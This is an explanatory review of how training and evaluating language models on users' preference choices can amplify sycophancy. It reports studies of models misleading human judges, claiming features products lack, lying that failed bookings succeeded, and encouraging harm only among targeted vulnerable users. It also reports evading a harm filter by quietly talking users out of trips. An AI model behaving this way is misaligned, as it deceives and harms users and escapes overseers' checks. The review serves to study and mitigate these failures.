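Experts notice errors that other users miss. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe an expert in Italian comics who questioned a model until they caught it inventing something. By contrast, in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices debugging machine-learning code did poorly with a highly sycophantic assistant, which reinforced their misconceptions. Most of them could see that their code still wasn't working but did not notice the sycophancy.

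In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants judged a chatbot's answers while searching for information. They were more likely to accept a correct answer if they knew the topic or saw more source links from another AI system. People who thought a question was difficult for the chatbot were more likely to reject its correct answer.

Trust in chatbots also improved accuracy in these cases, but it would do so even if people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, because anyone who accepts every answer is right whenever the chatbot is. Sources and knowledge are useful for preference data only if they also help people reject wrong answers.

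Hiring experts changes rankings less than it changes individual labels. Jha found that experts and crowdworkers ranked the models in the same order, although even two experts often disagreed about a particular pair. Expert judgements may also make rankings more stable. According to MIT's *Study*, researchers had to remove 83 of 2,575 judgements to change the top model on a platform with expert annotators, but only two votes on another platform. However, the expert platform also used better prompts, and its leading models may have been further apart.

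### Three cases that look the same in the data

A vote for a less accurate answer can mean that the user missed the error, or that they saw it and cared more about something else. Sometimes the question has no correct answer, so the vote reflects only taste or values. The stored record is the same in each case, but the developer should respond to each differently.

**The user misses the error.** Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from PRISM. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and nine of these had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a number slightly off or an invented book by a real author. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes.

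Another participant asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. This user noticed the relevant claims but thought true ones were false. More time or a clearer layout would probably not have changed the user's choice.

**The user sees the error but cares more about something else.** Someone choosing between two drafts of a wedding speech may notice a wrong date in the funnier one, pick it anyway and correct the date. The choice is sensible, but a reward model is then trained to score the draft with the wrong date higher.

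People choose an assistant partly for how the conversation feels, not only for the content of its advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice. The study doesn't show that anyone knowingly accepted a factual error.

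Some questions have no correct answer. Most of the 50 PRISM conversations were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals. Answers to questions of taste can still contain factual claims, and Arena found at least one checkable claim in 76% of its ordinary comparisons. For example, an answer about which city to visit might include a train fare. A single click would then combine the user's preference about the city with an unchecked claim about the fare.

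Even people who say they want the truth mean different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also read 1,500 PRISM participants' descriptions of how an AI should behave, and truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49%. Some of them wanted expert consensus, some wanted all sides of a question, and some wanted views that others find unacceptable. On a disputed topic, they could choose different answers and each believe they had picked the truthful one.

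For questions that do have a correct answer, let n be the chance that the user notices the error. Let v be the chance that they choose the correct answer after noticing it, and g the chance that they choose it without noticing:

P(chooses the correct answer) = nv + (1 − n)g

Suppose users choose the correct answer 65% of the time. They might notice the error in 30% of cases, choose correctly whenever they notice it, and guess the rest of the time (n = 0.3, v = 1, g = 0.5). Or they might always notice the error but still prefer the wrong answer 35% of the time (n = 1, v = 0.65). Source links could help users notice more errors in the first case, but not in the second, where they already notice every error.

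To tell these apart, a developer could point out the error to a sample of users after they choose, then ask whether they had noticed it and whether they would now choose differently. The second question is more useful, because some users might claim to have noticed an error they had missed.

### Which prompts give trustworthy pairs

A user's choice is most reliable when the request concerns something they can see or already know. If an assistant rewrites a user's email, for example, the user knows what they meant and can read the result. Users can also reliably judge an answer's tone, whether it follows the requested format, and whether it is on topic. For questions of taste, a user's choice is the best evidence of what that user wants, but weaker evidence of what other people want.

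Code falls in between, because users can test it but may choose before they do. The choice can reflect whether the code works if the user runs both versions first, but otherwise it mostly reflects how the code and its explanation look. The assistant's developer could ask again after the user has tried the result, as Liang and colleagues' distinction suggests, but fewer people would probably reply, and they would have tried only one of the two answers.

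Users' choices are least reliable when they ask medical, legal or technical questions in a field they don't know, especially when the two answers contradict each other on a fact. Arena's fact-check found models least accurate on legal and government tasks, where an ordinary user would struggle to catch a mistake.

The developer can keep some of these pairs by having experts or search tools check both answers first. If only one is correct, the developer can label it as the better answer without relying on the click. If both are correct, the click is useful. The user who takes lisinopril can't judge whether ibuprofen is safe, but they can choose the clearer of two accurate warnings.

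## What models learn when they are trained or selected on such choices

One user who picks a wrong answer does little harm, but training can turn a modest bias across many users' choices into a strong habit in the assistant. How much this reduces accuracy depends on what other answers the model can produce.

### From a lean to a habit

Suppose that polish, meaning a fluent and confident style, is worth 1 unit of score to users, and that an error costs an answer 3 units if the user notices it. Both figures are assumptions. One answer is polished but wrong, and the other is plain but correct. Users who notice the error put the polished answer 2 units below the plain one, so they pick it 12% of the time. Users who miss the error put it 1 unit above and pick it 73% of the time. If users notice the error in 20% of cases, the polished wrong answer wins:

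0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.73 = 61%

It loses only once users notice the error in more than about 38% of cases.

| Users notice the error in | Polished wrong answer beats plain correct one | Polished correct answer beats polished wrong one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% of cases | 73% | 50% |
| 20% | 61% | 59% |
| 38% | 50% | 67% |
| 60% | 36% | 77% |
| 100% | 12% | 95% |

The Bradley–Terry model converts a 61% win rate into a score gap of 0.44. Suppose the assistant initially writes the plain correct answer 90% of the time and the polished wrong one 10% of the time. If training reaches the best balance of score against penalty, it multiplies the odds of the polished answer by exp(0.44/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. When β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 80, and the assistant writes the polished wrong answer about 90% of the time, although only 61% of the choices favoured it.

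The argument fails if the model can write an answer that is both polished and correct. If users notice 20% of errors, they choose that answer over the polished wrong one 59% of the time. Users who miss the error split evenly between the two, so the overall preference for the correct answer comes from those who notice it. The score gap is 0.37, and at the same β, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 40.

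The model doesn't have this option when it can't work out the answer, or when the truth is unwelcome and no honest wording is as attractive as a false promise. It can also gain by making its errors harder to notice. If users notice 10% of errors instead of 20%, the polished wrong answer beats the plain correct one 67% of the time, and the polished correct answer beats the polished wrong one only 55% of the time.

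Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general form of this argument for answers that agree with a user's false belief. They prove that training makes such agreement more common on a prompt exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than its correcting answers, where r is an answer's score and a smaller β means stronger training pressure. Under weak pressure, the result depends on which kind of answer has the higher average score, but under strong pressure a few very high-scoring answers can determine it.

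For example, suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 5. The correcting answers have a much higher average score. With β at 1, their average weight is 2.7, compared with 2.5 for agreeing answers, so training makes the assistant correct users slightly more often. With β at 0.5, the average weights are 7.4 and 221, so training pushes the assistant towards the rare agreeing answers that score 5, although a developer who checked only the average scores would expect it to correct users more.

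Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for a system that writes several answers and shows the one with the highest score, as Chai's did. Neither method has much agreement to amplify if the model almost never agrees with false beliefs. In their experiments, scores often favoured agreement, and those scores shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

### When the model can't know the answer

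In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

The researchers trained one reward model for the story questions on about 39,000 Chatbot Arena votes, which are real side-by-side choices, and another on people's judgements of arguments about such stories. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

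They then hired 35 people to judge the story answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 student programmers to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Judges earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they accepted an output and how often they accepted a wrong one.

| Training signal | Change in outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
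| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Judgements of story arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Two simple tests per program | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. The judges put in at least as much effort after training as before, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the judges wrote. One such program passed 27% of the problem's full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58% but failed the judge's first test.

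In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-examined the code and found a simpler reason why the story models did not become more accurate. The training code cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer from the remaining text. The reward models were given the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. The assistant usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so a persuasive argument was almost the only way to earn a higher score. When the researchers repeated the training, the resulting models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

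Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. With a general reward model, like the one Wen and colleagues had trained on arena votes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Restoring the missing text therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the added reasoning also had some effect.

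As the worked example predicts, a model that could find the right answer learned to give it, even from a reward that measured general preference. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges, so nobody knows whether the better model's remaining errors would also have been harder to catch. They also did not retrain the programming models. Cuts affected about a third of the programming problems, and the reward in that task came from automatic tests instead of people's choices.

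Wen and colleagues' human study is still good evidence that a trained model can mislead careful judges, but weak evidence of how often training on ordinary votes has this effect. The closest equivalent to the study's setup in a product is a question whose correct answer is unavailable to both the assistant and the reward model.

### When the truth is unwelcome

In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiments, the assistant could see every product's features, so it could always tell the truth. But an honest assistant has to disappoint a customer when no product has the feature they want, as in the 8K television example.

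Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on simulated side-by-side choices. A larger language model played a customer and picked the better of two conversations, producing 10,000 training pairs for each kind of advice. In one version, the customer chose right after the conversations. In the other, which the researchers call hindsight, the customer first learned how the purchase had turned out.

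Training on immediate choices raised the simulated customers' satisfaction but lowered the actual value of their purchases, which eventually fell below zero. The model learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on hindsight choices raised both satisfaction and value.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with help from the two trained models. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the product met their requirements. Value ranges from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

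| Model trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Value | Regret rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate choices | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight choices | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first column matters for choosing models as well as training them. A developer who compared these two models by users' immediate ratings would have found almost no difference, although one left customers worse off than if they had bought nothing. The purchases were imaginary and participants chose from a fixed set of questions, so the effect could differ in size in real shopping. But the ratings came from real people, who did not detect the false claims before they saw the outcome.

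In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Each rating covered a single conversation rather than comparing two. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users could not see the tool and disliked hearing about the failure, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users who wanted to do something harmful gave better ratings when the assistant encouraged them, and it learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

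Few real users would reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character in the prompt and encouraged only them, behaving normally with everyone else. Its results on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

A reward model can learn this distinction because its score depends on the prompt as well as the answer. Averages over all users would barely show the distinction. If the new behaviour won every side-by-side choice among 2% of users and changed nothing for the rest, its overall win rate would be 51% instead of 50%. The risk is greater in a product that remembers earlier chats than in an arena, where the model usually has no information about the visitor beyond the prompt.

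Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, so the study shows that models can learn to find and exploit such users but doesn't measure how common they are. Seeing an honest answer beside the harmful one might also change what a vulnerable user prefers, but ratings of single answers can't test this. Carroll, who helped lead this study, also helped write the critique of Wen and colleagues. In that critique, Carroll and his coauthors accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider users' feedback a different and better-documented danger than paid workers' judgements.

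### What happened in deployed assistants

Evidence from real products comes from real users, but companies change many things at once and seldom publish the details. The signals also differ from case to case.

| Case | What people supplied | How the company used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta AI, test versions | Love reactions to single answers | To train a reward model and then the assistant |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Thumbs ratings | To train the assistant, as one reward among several |
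| The same GPT-4o update | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns | To judge the update in tests before launch |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Side-by-side choices on live traffic | To evaluate the new model |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Arena votes | To rank an experimental version |

**Meta AI.** The two test versions that earned 9.7% and 28% more Love reactions scored lower on helpfulness under a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' pairwise preferences. The average score fell from 1.53 to 1.46 in the first version and to 1.28 in the second, which put more weight on Love.

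Han and colleagues found that the answers had become more cheerful without becoming longer. People often send a heart to end a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The share of answers with that word rose from 0.7% to 2.0% in the first version and 2.8% in the second. Answers from both versions contained about half as many follow-up questions as before. Those from the second sometimes included a goodbye turn after turn, such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

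At a base rate of 0.1%, a 28% increase means 128 hearts per 100,000 answers instead of 100. To gain those 28 hearts, Meta changed the assistant's tone for everyone in the test group, including the great majority who never react. Users were assigned to the versions at random and only the weight on Love differed, so the result is strong evidence that a model will learn whatever accompanies a positive reaction.

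The case is weaker evidence about accuracy. The researchers found their Love reward model poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, but they published no test of the trained assistants' factual accuracy. The case also has limited relevance to side-by-side choices. The question put to the user probably matters more than the absence of pairs, since the researchers found that a reward model trained on single labels from Anthropic's data was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the original pairs. Users often give a heart to mean "thanks, goodbye", but a user who has to choose between two answers mid-task has little reason to pick the one with a farewell.

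The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined a reward from thumbs ratings with changes involving memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the problem. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

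OpenAI uses side-by-side choices to evaluate models before launch. It gives a new model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. The results suggested that users liked the update. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to trust the users' response. It completed the launch on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

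OpenAI doesn't give separate results for the side-by-side comparisons, so they may have been less favourable than the other measures. Still, the case shows how users' approval can mislead in both training and testing. If users give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them during training, they are likely to favour such responses again in the test, which then appears to confirm that the training worked.

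xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that users preferred the new model to the previous one in 64.78% of blind comparisons on live traffic during a two-week rollout, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.6. However, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows that the new model gave way to users more often. When a user asked a factual question and suggested a wrong answer, the sycophancy rate was 0.07 for Grok 4, 0.19 for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before it answers and 0.23 for the version that answers directly. On a separate test of lying under pressure, the rate was 0.43 for Grok 4, 0.49 for the reasoning version and 0.46 for the direct version.

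xAI also reported that the direct version of Grok 4.1 made fewer factual errors than Grok 4 Fast, an earlier quick model. Both models answered questions from real users and had web search. The two findings are compatible because a model can become better at looking up facts and still give in more easily when the user suggests a wrong one.

xAI's account doesn't show that side-by-side choices caused the rise in sycophancy. The company describes the live comparisons as an evaluation. It used other AI models as reward models to improve style and personality, and its training also included unspecified human feedback. It also trained the model to be less sycophantic and says that this helped. The case does show that a model can clearly win side-by-side choices while becoming much more sycophantic, so a developer can't use such a win to rule out an increase in sycophancy.

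Later figures are much lower. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published in August, gives a sycophancy rate of 0.04%, compared with 0.01% for Grok 4.5. Both figures come from a different, internal test, so the drop from Grok 4.1 may reflect the test as well as the model. The card says that training used human and synthetic rewards, but not whether the human rewards included users' choices. A model trained partly on human feedback can evidently score low on sycophancy, but the figures can't show whether xAI changed how it uses its users' preferences.

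In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, describing it as optimised for conversation. It ranked second, while the version that Meta released to developers was ranked later and placed far lower. A high rank may therefore belong to a model that developers can't use. Because the two versions shared much of their training, the difference also suggests that tuning a model's conversational manner can win many votes. It doesn't show that Meta trained the experimental version on arena votes, or that this version was less accurate.

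### Waiting for the outcome

Delayed judgement is the best-supported remedy for answers that make false promises, based on the results with hindsight choices. The shopping model trained on hindsight choices also improved on tests outside shopping. Its average score on one set of tests for invented information was 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after training on immediate choices. Its tendency to change answers to suit the user fell only slightly.

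Liang and colleagues used a language model to simulate the outcome of each purchase instead of waiting for real ones, and the simulated customer judged the conversation in light of that outcome. This works only if the simulation does not depend on what the assistant told the customer. Otherwise, if the assistant falsely says a product has an 8K screen, the simulated customer will receive one and be pleased with it. An independent simulation can still contain mistakes, but it gives the assistant no incentive to cause them.

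This remedy suits products whose features are on record, but it is less promising when harm is rare or hard to see. A user who takes ibuprofen with lisinopril and feels no ill effects may still prefer the reassuring answer a week later. A simulation could show the risk only if the developer built it on reliable medical information, which the developer could also use to check the answers directly.

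### Rewarding correct answers

Wen and colleagues also trained their models on correctness, rewarding the story model only for the right choice and the programming model only for passing every test. Both models became more accurate, and the number of wrong outputs the judges accepted rose far less than it had after training on the imperfect rewards.

However, the story model's explanations did not improve, because the reward did not depend on them. Judges often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. An assistant trained only on checkable results could be right without helping users understand why, and users' choices are useful evidence of whether an answer helps them understand. A developer could combine checks with users' preferences by using the preferences only among answers that have passed a check.

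The check must also be thorough. A reward for passing two simple tests was checkable, but it produced programs that looked right and weren't. Many questions people ask assistants have no test, so the developer has to hope that accuracy learned on questions with tests carries over to the rest.

### Giving users' choices less weight

Giving the users' score less weight weakens training's push towards polished wrong answers. In the worked example, these rose from 10% of answers to 90% with the score at full weight. With the penalty unchanged, they would rise to 29% at a weight of 0.3 and to 15% at a weight of 0.1. But a lower weight also weakens the useful preference for polished answers that are correct over those that are wrong. At a weight of 0.3, training multiplies the odds of a polished correct answer over a polished wrong one by 3 instead of 40.

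Meta's results follow the same pattern. The assistant lost about 5% of its helpfulness score with the smaller weight on Love and 16% with the larger one. With the smaller weight, it did not repeat its goodbyes, but the gain in Love reactions was also less certain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues found that trying several weights effectively limited the damage but did not remove it.

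Part of the problem may have come from how Meta combined the rewards. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so an answer to a prompt in the Love set could earn a high score without being helpful. The researchers suggest, but did not test, rewarding Love only when the helpfulness score is high, which would let the assistant say goodbye at the end of a chat but not in the middle.

The GPT-4o update shows a different problem with weights. Each added reward reduces the relative influence of the existing ones, so several changes that look harmless individually can together leave the main reward too weak. Developers therefore need to test the final combination as well as each change.

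### Penalties and filters

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops sycophancy from increasing. The correction is a penalty on answers that agree with the user. If agreeing answers all scored 0.44 more than correcting ones, a penalty of 0.44 would cancel the advantage. This stage of training would then leave the assistant as sycophantic as it was before.

Penalizing all agreement would also discourage the assistant from agreeing with users when they are right, which is often. To penalize only agreement with false beliefs, the developer has to know which beliefs are false. This is easiest for factual questions, where directly rewarding accuracy would also work. It is harder to say what the assistant should correct on contested or personal matters, where the GPT-4o update did much of its harm.

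As a broader defence, Williams and colleagues mixed up to 75% ordinary safety data into the training, but this did little to reduce harmful behaviour. The models still scored better on sycophancy and toxicity tests, so the added data made them look safer than they were.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully, whatever rating the user had given. This often helped. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned a less obvious way to earn good ratings, which the filter missed. The assistant began talking users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

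### Letting experts block a launch

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

The evidence for an expert veto is a single case in which the experts were right and the user data was misleading. Some of these expert testers disliked the change in tone, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI has not said how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well, so it is unclear how many good updates would be blocked by acting on every such doubt. A veto is most useful when experts examine something that users can't easily judge, such as whether advice is safe, rather than express their own taste.

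Experts and standard tests can both miss behaviour that appears only with certain users. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend examining the assistant's answers to the kinds of prompts it was trained on. The language model they used to do this detected open encouragement of harm but often missed subtler behaviour, such as steering users away from a booking.
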